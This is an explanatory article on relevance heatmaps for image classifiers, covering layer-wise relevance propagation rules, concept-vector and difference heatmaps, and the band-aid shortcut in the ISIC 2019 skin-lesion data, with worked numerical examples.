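# Relevance heatmaps for image classifiers: layer-wise relevance propagation, CAV-predictor heatmaps and difference heatmaps

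## Three heatmaps and the questions they answer

A relevance heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image that shows how much each region contributed to a number a neural network computed from that image. Researchers use these heatmaps to find out why an image classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, gave a particular answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one established way to make them. It passes a single output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a signed share of the score, called its relevance.

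What a heatmap shows depends on the score LRP starts from. If LRP starts from the score for a class, it produces a class heatmap, which shows which regions supported or opposed that class. If it starts from the score of a small concept detector built on the network's inner layers, it produces a CAV-predictor heatmap, which shows where the network detects that concept, such as a band-aid or a watermark. A difference heatmap is the difference between the class heatmaps from before and after a repair to the network, and it shows which regions lost or gained influence. The main use of all three is to catch classifiers that reach right answers from the wrong evidence and to check whether a repair has worked.

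### Class scores, layers and directions

A classifier receives an image as a long list of pixel values. A deep network transforms that list in stages, its layers: each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and hands on the result. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

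$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

LRP usually starts from the logit, with any final softmax removed, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes. The likely reason is that softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes. "Melanoma" can therefore become more probable because its own logit rose or because another class's fell. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 88%, and so do logits of 5 and 3. Starting from the logit keeps the evidence for one class separate from the rest, but the heatmap then explains only that class's score, not why it was higher than the others.

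Each hidden layer between the pixels and the logits computes a set of values for an image, called latent activations. In a convolutional network, these form a grid of positions with several channels at each position. Flattening the grid gives a list of $m$ numbers, which can be treated as a point in an $m$-dimensional space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed that a concept people recognise can correspond to a direction in that space. They gathered images with and without the concept, fitted a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept activation vector (CAV).

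With a CAV $v$ for layer $l$, a new image $x$ gets a concept score from how far its activations $a_l(x)$ reach along that direction:

$$s(x) = v^\top a_l(x)$$

A single neuron would be a simpler way to represent a concept than a CAV, but Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, give three reasons against it: several neurons can carry the same concept, one neuron can react to several unrelated concepts, and a network probably holds more concepts than it has neurons. When they ranked medical images by how likely each was to contain a known artifact, CAVs generally did better than the best single neuron. Using a CAV still means assuming that a concept lies along a straight line, and how well this holds varies with the concept and the layer.

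### Band-aids in the skin-lesion data

The running example comes from ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, 2026) describe it as 25,331 images in nine diagnostic categories, including melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and melanocytic nevus, the common mole. Some photographs show a brightly coloured band-aid next to the lesion. According to Anders, Weber and colleagues (*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, 2020), these band-aids occur only in the melanocytic nevus class, which is benign and the largest class.

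A band-aid has no bearing on whether a lesion is malignant, but in this collection it always identifies the class, and training strengthens whatever helps predict the label. A feature that correlates with a class in the training data but should not decide it is called an artifact. Another common name is Clever Hans feature, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s until a 1907 investigation found that it was reacting to the questioner's body language.

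Papers differ on what the band-aids are and how exclusively they occur with benign lesions. Pahde and colleagues write that they occur "dominantly" with benign lesions, which is weaker than "only". Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them patches and find them in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones in a different selection from the ISIC archive. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, describe the same objects as colour calibration charts and count them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and none of 2,506 malignant ones. What the objects are matters little for the argument, as long as the association is strong. Wegley and colleagues found other possible artifacts in ISIC 2019: dark vignetted borders in 9,187 images, ruler marks in 3,445 and surgical ink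 in 621.

Test accuracy is a poor check for this. Anders and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on ISIC 2019 and held out a tenth of the images for testing, because the collection has no labelled test set. The network reached 82.15% accuracy on the held-out images. But those images come from the same collection and contain the same association, so treating a band-aid as proof of a mole raises the network's accuracy. The data include no images of a melanoma beside a band-aid, which would expose the error.

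Nauta and colleagues trained one VGG-16 on the archive images as they were, and another on a version in which an image-filling model had painted skin over the patches. The two networks performed similarly on the full test set. The original network recognised 90.2% of malignant lesions and 75.0% of benign ones, and the retrained network recognised 86.8% and 77.5%. When the researchers left images with patches out of the test, recognition of benign lesions fell by a similar amount for both networks, to 53.7% and 58.6%, perhaps because patches tend to appear in photographs that are easy to classify anyway. But when they pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, the original network's recognition rate on those images fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

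The retrained network's figure also fell, from 83.9% to 51.2%, although its training images no longer contained patches, so learned reliance cannot explain all of the first drop. Nauta and colleagues think the retrained network's figure probably fell because the pasted patches were unlike anything it had seen in training. The gap between the two networks is still very large, and the ordinary test scores did not reveal it. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists similar failures in medical imaging, language models and sensor networks.

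A pasting experiment requires somebody to already suspect the patches, and a heatmap can raise that suspicion.

### What each map shows

For a linear model the contribution of each pixel is plain. The score is a sum of terms, each a weight times a pixel value, plus a constant, and each term is that pixel's contribution. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sought the same kind of breakdown for non-linear classifiers:

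$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score and $R_d$ is the relevance of pixel $d$. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. LRP computes these values by dividing the score one layer at a time, using formulas called propagation rules and keeping the total the same from layer to layer. Applied to the "melanocytic nevus" logit of a photograph with a band-aid, LRP produces a class heatmap, in which strong positive relevance on the band-aid is the warning sign. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page by Fraunhofer HHI, the institute where much of this work began, LRP can produce a heatmap for any possible prediction, not just the class the network chose, so the same photograph also has a melanoma heatmap.

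To make the CAV-predictor heatmap, Anders and colleagues replace every layer after a chosen layer $l$ with the linear concept classifier. The resulting network classifies images by whether they contain a band-aid. LRP then divides the band-aid score, rather than the score for the class "melanocytic nevus", among the pixels.

The difference heatmap compares the original classifier with a corrected version, for instance one with the band-aid direction removed from its latent activations. It subtracts the corrected model's class heatmap from the original's, so regions that lost relevance appear red and regions that gained it appear blue. In the band-aid images that Anders and colleagues present, with the CAV taken from a late layer, the CAV-predictor heatmaps concentrate on the band-aids, and the difference heatmaps show relevance falling there and rising on the moles.

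### Detecting a band-aid without using it

The three heatmaps show different things, as a toy example illustrates. Suppose a hidden layer computes just two numbers: $a_1$, which responds to band-aids, and $a_2$, which responds to a mole's pigment pattern. For one photograph, $a_1 = 4$ and $a_2 = 3$. Network A computes its nevus logit as $2a_2 = 6$. Network B has the same layers up to and including this one but computes the logit as $a_1 + 2a_2 = 10$.

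The band-aid direction is $(1, 0)$ and the band-aid score is 4 in both networks, so their CAV-predictor heatmaps are identical, with the band-aid in red. In the class heatmaps, the band-aid receives no relevance in network A and 4 of the 10 units in network B. Only network B has the problem, and we cannot tell this from the CAV-predictor heatmaps.

Suppose a mitigation sets the weight on $a_1$ in network B to zero. The difference heatmap shows a loss of 4 units on the band-aid, but the CAV-predictor heatmap stays the same because nothing before the cut has changed. In real networks, both methods that Anders and colleagues apply to hidden layers also leave the network unaltered up to the chosen layer, so a CAV-predictor heatmap at that layer can't show whether the mitigation worked.

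Kim and colleagues found that a trained network can detect a cue, even a perfectly reliable one, without relying mainly on it. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see roughly what each one depended on. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture than on the caption, including the network whose training captions were always right, although the researchers could still fit a CAV for the caption. For cucumbers, some of the networks did rely on the caption.

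The class heatmap also doesn't show which feature the network has picked up. Red on a band-aid could come from the colour, the rounded edge or something that merely tends to appear in the same place. If there is no relevance on a band-aid, the network may have no representation of band-aids, or it may represent them without using them. The difference heatmap shows how much relevance has changed, but not how much remains. A region that went from 8 units to 6 looks the same as one that went from 2 to 0, though in the first case most of the reliance is still there.

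The table shows how the band-aid region would appear in four situations. It is idealised because it assumes that the heatmaps are accurate and that the CAV stands for band-aids wherever the network represents them.

| Situation | Class heatmap of the original model | CAV-predictor heatmap | Difference heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network does not represent band-aids | near zero | no concentration on the band-aid | near zero |
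| Network represents band-aids but does not use them for the class | near zero | red | near zero |
| Network uses band-aids, mitigation works | red | red | red |
| Network uses band-aids, mitigation fails | red | red | near zero |

Cover any one of the three heatmap columns and two of the rows become impossible to tell apart.

### Where the three heatmaps came from

Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015, for neural networks and for bag-of-words models, an older family of image classifiers. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs two years later, partly as an alternative to heatmaps. In their caption experiment, they showed 50 people two other types of pixel map, and the people correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing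 what machines really learn*, clustered large numbers of heatmaps to find classifiers with odd strategies, including one that used photographers' watermarks to help it recognise horses. Anders and colleagues combined these methods, using LRP to find artifacts, CAVs to model them, LRP again to see what the CAVs had captured, and difference heatmaps to inspect the corrected models. They posted a first preprint in 2019, and *Information Fusion* published the work in 2022. Pahde and colleagues have since used CAV-based heatmaps to locate band-aids and rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays.

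## Computing a relevance heatmap for a class

All three heatmaps come from the same backward calculation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). But LRP is a family of formulas, and applying different ones to the same network and photograph can produce visibly different heatmaps.

### From the image to the score and back

The software first runs an ordinary forward pass on the image and stores the activations of every layer. The user then picks the score to explain, normally the logit of the predicted class. If the prediction is wrong, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest starting from a different class, such as the true one. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, codes this choice as a mask that multiplies the selected class's logit by 1 and all the others by 0. The resulting list is the relevance of the output layer.

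LRP then works its way down. Say that neuron $k$ holds relevance $R_k$. During the forward pass, each of its inputs $j$ contributed $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$, the input's activation times the connecting weight. LRP splits $R_k$ in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}} R_k$$

The outer sum is needed because one neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer and receives a share of relevance from each. The software repeats this step layer by layer until it reaches the image. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the last step adds their relevances to get one value per pixel.

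For each layer, Montavon's code adds up the contributions to each neuron, divides the neuron's relevance by that total, sends the quotients back through the weights, and multiplies the result at each input by that input's activation. Deep-learning libraries can do the third step with their ordinary gradient routine. A heatmap therefore takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training, and Samek and colleagues put the speed at hundreds of heatmaps per second on a graphics processor.

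Montavon's example is a street photograph with a castle. VGG-16 gives it logits of 11.0 for "castle", 9.5 for "church" and 7.1 for "street sign". When LRP starts from the castle logit, it assigns positive relevance to the outline of the castle and negative relevance to a traffic sign and a roof on the left.

### One neuron by hand

For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, so the neuron's total is 1. If the neuron's relevance is also 1, the formula above, known in the literature as LRP-0, assigns relevance 3 to the first input and −2 to the second. The first input receives three times the neuron's relevance, and the second input's negative share brings the sum back to 1.

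LRP preserves the total in this way at every neuron, and so from one layer to the next and all the way to the pixels:

$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} R_d = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = f(x)$$

This is the conservation principle. Anders and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current that flows into a junction must flow out. Because of conservation, relevance is measured in units of the logit, whereas many other heatmap methods only rank pixels. A band-aid with a relevance of 4, for example, accounts for 4 units of the logit.

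In real networks the principle holds only approximately because biases and stabilisers absorb some of the relevance, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes. A bias is a learned constant that a neuron adds to its inputs for every image. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its total rises to 2, and LRP-0 assigns 1.5 to the first input, −1 to the second and 0.5 to the bias, so only half a unit of relevance passes back towards the pixels.

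Opinions differ on whether the bias's share of the relevance is lost. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point out that Bach and colleagues count the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1, so no relevance is lost. However, the heatmap doesn't show that neuron. Software can instead spread the bias's share evenly over the inputs or leave the bias out of the calculation. Both options restore the sum, but they credit the pixels with a contribution that would be there for any image.

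### The propagation rules

LRP-0 can assign very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. If the second weight changes from −1 to −1.49, the contributions become 3 and −2.98, and a relevance of 1 becomes 150 for one input and −149 for the other. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, attribute the poor heatmaps they got from LRP-0 on VGG-16 to such small denominators.

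Dividing by small numbers can only be part of the explanation. If every layer uses LRP-0, a neuron that barely fires also holds very little relevance, and the two small numbers cancel. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) notes that in a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total is negative, the result is then identical to multiplying each input by its gradient. The gradient of a deep network changes sharply between almost identical images. This effect, called gradient shattering, makes the heatmap noisy even when the small numbers cancel.

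LRP-$\varepsilon$ adds a small stabiliser to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_i z_{ik}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the example neuron's denominator is 2, so its inputs receive 1.5 and −1, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining half unit of relevance. The absorbed share shrinks as the neuron's total grows, and at a total of 99 it would be only 1%. LRP-$\varepsilon$ therefore mostly reduces the relevance passed through neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory. It does not change the ratio between positive and negative shares within a neuron.

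LRP-$\gamma$ changes that ratio by enlarging the positive weights:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)} R_k$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight of 3 counts as 6 and the weight of −1 stays the same. The contributions are now 6 and −2, their total is 4, and the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. No relevance is lost, and the negative share is a quarter of what LRP-0 assigned.

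LRP-$\alpha\beta$ handles positive and negative contributions separately and then combines them:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the first input, the only positive contributor, receives 2, and the second receives −1. Notation varies between papers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, like Nyiri and Gibaru, write the condition as $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so in their notation this setting is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$.

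Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The first input then gets a relevance of 1 and the second gets 0. According to *Playing the network backward*, the z-plus rule is the same as Excitation Backprop, which other researchers developed separately. LRP-$\gamma$ approaches the z-plus rule as $\gamma$ grows.

| Rule | Input 1 (contributed 3) | Input 2 (contributed −2) | Sum |
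|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-$\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| LRP-$\gamma$, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LRP-$\alpha\beta$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron is the same in every row, and its second input lowers its total. But the relevance of that input ranges from −2 to 0 across the rows, so the amount of negative relevance in a heatmap depends on the rule as well as on the network.

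### Rules for the pixels

LRP-$\gamma$ and LRP-$\alpha\beta$ assume that a layer's inputs are positive or zero. ReLU outputs satisfy this, but pixel values often do not, because most programs first shift and rescale the image, which makes dark pixels negative. The first layer therefore usually has its own rule.

The z-B rule uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l$ and $h$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^+ - h\,w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l\,w_{i'j}^+ - h\,w_{i'j}^- \right)} R_j$$

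The numerator equals $(x_i - l)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h)\,w_{ij}^-$, which can't be negative. The rule thus measures how far a pixel lies from the value that would have activated the neuron least. If black is coded as 0, LRP-0 can never give a black pixel any relevance, even if the network's output depends on that spot being dark. Under the z-B rule, a black pixel with a negative weight gets a share of the relevance. In Montavon's heatmaps of handwritten digits, which use this rule, two bars of empty background next to a "3" are relevant, and he explains that ink there would turn the digit into an 8.

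The flat rule ignores weights and activations and divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, so the example neuron's inputs would get 0.5 each. It shows which patch of the image feeds into a neuron, but not which details in the patch mattered. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use it to control the heatmap's resolution. Applying it only to the first layer keeps most of the detail, while applying it to all the convolutional layers turns the heatmap into a coarse blob over the object.

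### The link to Taylor expansions

Several of these rules began as practical recipes, and deep Taylor decomposition later gave most of them a common justification. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a sum with one term per input, and each term can serve as that input's contribution. A single expansion of a whole deep network works badly, because the gradient is erratic and good reference points are hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant $c_k$, which gives

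$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = (a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k$$

where $\tilde a$ is the reference point. The choice of reference point determines the rule. LRP-0 compares the example neuron's inputs (1, 2) with (0, 0). LRP-$\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 1$ compares them with (0.5, 1), where the neuron still outputs 0.5, exactly the amount that the stabiliser absorbs. With $\gamma = 1$ the reference point is (0.5, 1.5), and with z-plus it is (2/3, 2). The neuron's output just reaches zero at both of these.

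Samek and colleagues argue from this that LRP-$\varepsilon$ and LRP-$\gamma$ give better explanations than LRP-0, because their reference points lie closer to the actual data. The framework provides no reference point for the flat rule or for LRP-$\alpha\beta$ with a $\beta$ other than 0.

### Why one network gets several rules

Early applications of LRP used a single rule in every layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the problems this causes with a photograph of a dog and a cat, which VGG-16 can classify as "Bernese Mountain Dog" or "Tiger Cat". Using LRP-0 in every layer produces heatmaps with fine-grained scatter. Using $\alpha = 1$ in every layer produces smooth heatmaps, but those for the dog and the cat mark nearly the same areas. This would be a serious defect in the skin-lesion example, where the user wants to know whether the band-aid supports "melanocytic nevus" in particular.

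A composite assigns different rules to different layers. The usual composite uses LRP-$\varepsilon$ or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, where the evidence for different classes separates, LRP-$\alpha\beta$ or LRP-$\gamma$ in the convolutional layers, where noise builds up, and z-B or flat at the input layer. Researchers had settled on this pattern by looking at heatmaps, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues then measured whether it helped.

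Two tests used photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Each measured the share of all positive relevance that fell inside the box of the class in question. One test ran CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, on about 10,000 images from the PASCAL VOC collection. The other ran VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Because a large box catches much of the relevance by chance, the tests also included a weighted version of the measure, which multiplies the share by the ratio of image area to box area, so that a heatmap that spreads relevance evenly scores 1.

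| Rules | VOC: share in box | VOC: weighted | ImageNet: share in box | ImageNet: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat at the image | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$, flat at the image | 0.535 | 2.598 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| $\alpha = 1$ throughout | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| Even spread | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

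The composites clearly do better on VOC, where one image often shows several classes. Their advantage is smaller on ImageNet, where the composite with $\alpha = 1$ does slightly worse than using $\alpha = 1$ in every layer when measured by the unweighted share. ImageNet objects fill much of the frame, which leaves little room for the methods to differ, and the gains on ImageNet come mainly from small objects.

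The measure also assumes that the network uses the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with a flat colour, and covering the object lowered the logit more. But a classifier that relied on band-aids would violate the assumption, and an accurate heatmap of it would get a low score. The experiment supports composites for networks that mostly use the object. Separate tests are needed to check whether a given heatmap reflects what a network uses.

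Samek and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$ throughout the image-processing part of a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes, because it had done better than a composite in earlier measurements on that kind of model. They also suggest trying it first on an unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no parameter to tune. To avoid tuning altogether, Nyiri and Gibaru use a rule that divides each contribution by the neuron's number of inputs instead of by the neuron's total. This avoids small denominators except at skip connections, but conservation then holds only up to a scaling factor.

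### The composites behind the band-aid heatmaps

Anders and colleagues use LRP-$\varepsilon$ near the output, LRP-$\gamma$ in the middle and z-B near the image, the same order as in Montavon's tutorial. For VGG-16, Montavon uses LRP-0 in the top layers, then LRP-$\varepsilon$ with a stabiliser set to a quarter of the typical size of a layer's totals, then LRP-$\gamma$ with $\gamma = 0.25$, and finally z-B.

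*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) also uses ISIC 2019, with VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, but its composite consists of LRP-$\varepsilon$, z-plus and flat. This affects negative relevance, because LRP-$\gamma$ can create new negative shares in every convolutional layer, while the z-plus and flat rules only keep the sign of the relevance they receive. All negative relevance in the paper's heatmaps therefore originates in the few layers that use LRP-$\varepsilon$, which in ResNet-18 is only the last layer.

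A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret if its composite is not stated, and heatmaps with different composites are not comparable. The description should also give the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ and any rescaling for display. For example, Bareeva and colleagues divide each heatmap by its largest absolute value, which keeps the proportions within an image but discards the total relevance.

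### Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

Convolutional and fully connected layers are both weighted sums, so the rules apply to them directly. An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, and relevance passes through it unchanged. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Samek and colleagues assign all of the layer's relevance to that value, while Montavon treats the layer as if it averaged the values.

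Batch normalisation, which many networks apply after each convolution, shifts and rescales every channel by constants fixed after training. If the convolution computes $\sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, and the normalisation subtracts $m_k$, divides by $d_k$, multiplies by $s_k$ and adds $t_k$, the two together compute

$$\sum_j a_j \frac{s_k w_{jk}}{d_k} + \frac{s_k (b_k - m_k)}{d_k} + t_k$$

The convolution and normalisation together are again a weighted sum plus a bias. Samek and colleagues recommend merging them into one layer before running LRP. Passing relevance through the normalisation unchanged is simpler but less exact, because it ignores the bias that the normalisation adds. Also, if the scale $s_k$ is negative, the convolution's positive weights lower the channel's output, so the z-plus rule assigns relevance to the wrong inputs.

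ResNet, a widely used family of networks, poses a harder problem. Its layers come in blocks, and a skip connection carries the input of each block around it and adds it to the block's output. LRP's original formula describes two consecutive layers and doesn't settle how much relevance should take the detour. In 2024, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compared two answers. One gives half to each path. The other divides the relevance by the size of what each path delivered, $h_s$ from the skip connection and $h_m$ from the block:

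$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R$$

If the skip connection outputs 3, the block outputs −2 and the relevance to be divided is 1, LRP-0 assigns them relevances of 3 and −2. Large relevances of opposite sign like these could build up over the 16 blocks of ResNet-50. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute values gives 0.6 and 0.4 instead. This keeps the calculation stable, but it also assigns positive relevance to the block, which lowered the total.

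Otsuki and colleagues combined this split with the z-plus rule and evaluated the heatmaps by adding and removing the most relevant pixels and tracking the network's confidence. On ImageNet, their method had a combined score of 54.5 points. Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces coarser heatmaps from a late layer, scored 37.1, and ordinary LRP scored 1.1. Splitting in half instead of by ratio lowered their method's score to 51.7.

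Part of the lead over Grad-CAM comes from a step that has nothing to do with skip connections: they round the finished heatmap to eight levels. In a slightly weaker version of the method, rounding alone raised the score from 37.6 to 51.0. It also means that the published heatmaps no longer add up to the network's output, although the unrounded relevances do. In 100 test images, their sum matched the predicted probability at all three depths that the researchers checked. (They start from the probability and not from the logit.)

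### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, a token. Its central operation, attention, replaces each token by a weighted average over all tokens:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = A\,V$$

The network computes the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ from the tokens, so the weights in $A$ depend on the image, whereas the weights of a convolution are the same for every image. If a band-aid patch influences the output, the credit could go to the value it passed on or to the patches that made the attention weight large. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales each token using the mean and spread of its own numbers, so the rescaling also depends on the image.

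*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons why earlier explanations of transformers were unreliable. Its solution was to treat the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants and send relevance only through the values. This leaves a weighted sum, to which the standard rules apply, but the heatmap then doesn't show how the network computed its attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the early implementations also applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not in the ordinary layers between them.

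Achtibat and colleagues also propagate relevance through the attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of the product $AV$ equally between its two factors and passes it unchanged through layer normalisation. For the softmax they derive a rule from a Taylor expansion:

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ is the matching output, and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the relevance arriving from the layer above. This rule doesn't conserve relevance among the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues defend this because a softmax outputs $1/N$ everywhere even if all $N$ inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias. They found that most variants that enforce strict conservation here were numerically unstable. They use LRP-$\gamma$ in the linear layers of vision transformers because noise was severe there,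 while LRP-$\varepsilon$ worked well for language models. In their tests, AttnLRP outperformed the alternatives on both kinds of model.

Later work mostly covers parts that AttnLRP leaves out. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier methods ignore the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position, and that this breaks conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines relevance rules for the individual operations in a deep-learning library's computation graph, so a new architecture doesn't need a new rule for each module.

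In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) study transformers that reduce the resolution in stages, such as Swin, which computes attention within small shifting windows. AttnLRP has no rules for the operations these transformers add, and a common stopgap is to use plain gradients wherever a rule is missing. In five such networks, this made the total relevance either collapse to exactly zero deep in the network or grow several times too large. The collapse happens because multiplying all the inputs to a normalisation by the same positive number doesn't change its output, and for any function with that property, the inputs multiplied by their gradients sum to zero.

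The faulty heatmaps looked normal and passed the usual localisation tests because their highest values were still on the object, even though they summed to zero. Comparing the sum of the relevances with the logit takes one line of code and would have caught the error, though a correct sum doesn't prove that the relevance is in the right places.

*HiLRP* reduces all the attention and resolution-changing operations to four types: linear maps, products of two image-dependent factors, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance. This kept the relevance bounded in the windowed, multi-axis and linear-attention networks where the stopgap failed. The four types don't cover MobileViT, which mixes transformer and convolutional stages, or state-space models, which process tokens in sequence without attention.

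### Software

Much of the recent work on convolutional networks uses Zennit, a PyTorch library that lets the user assign rules to layers as a composite. Bareeva and colleagues computed their ISIC heatmaps with it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had used two older packages, iNNvestigate for Keras and the LRP Toolbox for Caffe. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, supports transformers, and its documentation describes it as under active development.

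Zennit can also handle transformers if the user supplies the missing parts. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applies it to a weather model built on a later version of Swin. The paper uses $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in the linear and convolutional layers, passes relevance unchanged through layer normalisation and splits it equally at skip connections. To keep the heatmap aligned with the map underneath, the researchers had to write their own code for the shifting windows, which moves the relevance back by exactly as many positions as the network moved the tokens.

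## Reading red and blue regions

In a class heatmap, red regions raised the score that LRP started from, and blue regions lowered it. Stronger colours mean larger contributions. Relevance near zero appears as white in some papers and black in others, so a black patch may be a region that had no effect.

The colours refer to only one class score. In the heatmap for "melanocytic nevus", a red region is evidence that the mole is harmless. The same region can be blue or neutral in the melanoma heatmap of the same photograph.

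### Neutral, blue and evidence for another class

It is easy to confuse a region that has little relevance with one that has negative relevance, or with one that supports another class. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has only two classes, and three regions of a photograph contribute to its logits as follows:

| Region | Nevus logit | Melanoma logit | Nevus minus melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 0 | −4 | 4 |
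| Pigment of the mole | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Border of the mole | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Softmax turns logits of 4 for nevus and 0 for the other class into a 98% probability of nevus. The band-aid is neutral in the nevus heatmap because it did not change the nevus logit. But it lowered the other logit from 4 to 0, and without it the probability of nevus would be 50%. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) warn in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* that the heatmap for the class with the highest logit can miss a background feature that only lowers the logits of the other classes.

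A region that is red in one class's heatmap can be stronger evidence for another class. For example, the border of the mole is red in the nevus heatmap because it raised the nevus logit by 1, but it also raised the melanoma logit by 3, so it made "nevus" less probable.

The only blue region in either heatmap is the band-aid in the melanoma heatmap. Blue means that the band-aid lowered the melanoma logit. It doesn't imply that the band-aid raised the nevus logit, and in this example the band-aid did not raise it. In a two-class network with a single output, however, high values mean one class and low values the other, so evidence against one class is always evidence for the other.

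A neutral region may also contain positive and negative contributions that cancelled, or negative contributions that the propagation rule ignored.

### Choosing the score to explain

When the network misclassifies an image, the heatmap for the true class shows which regions counted as evidence for that class and which counted against it.

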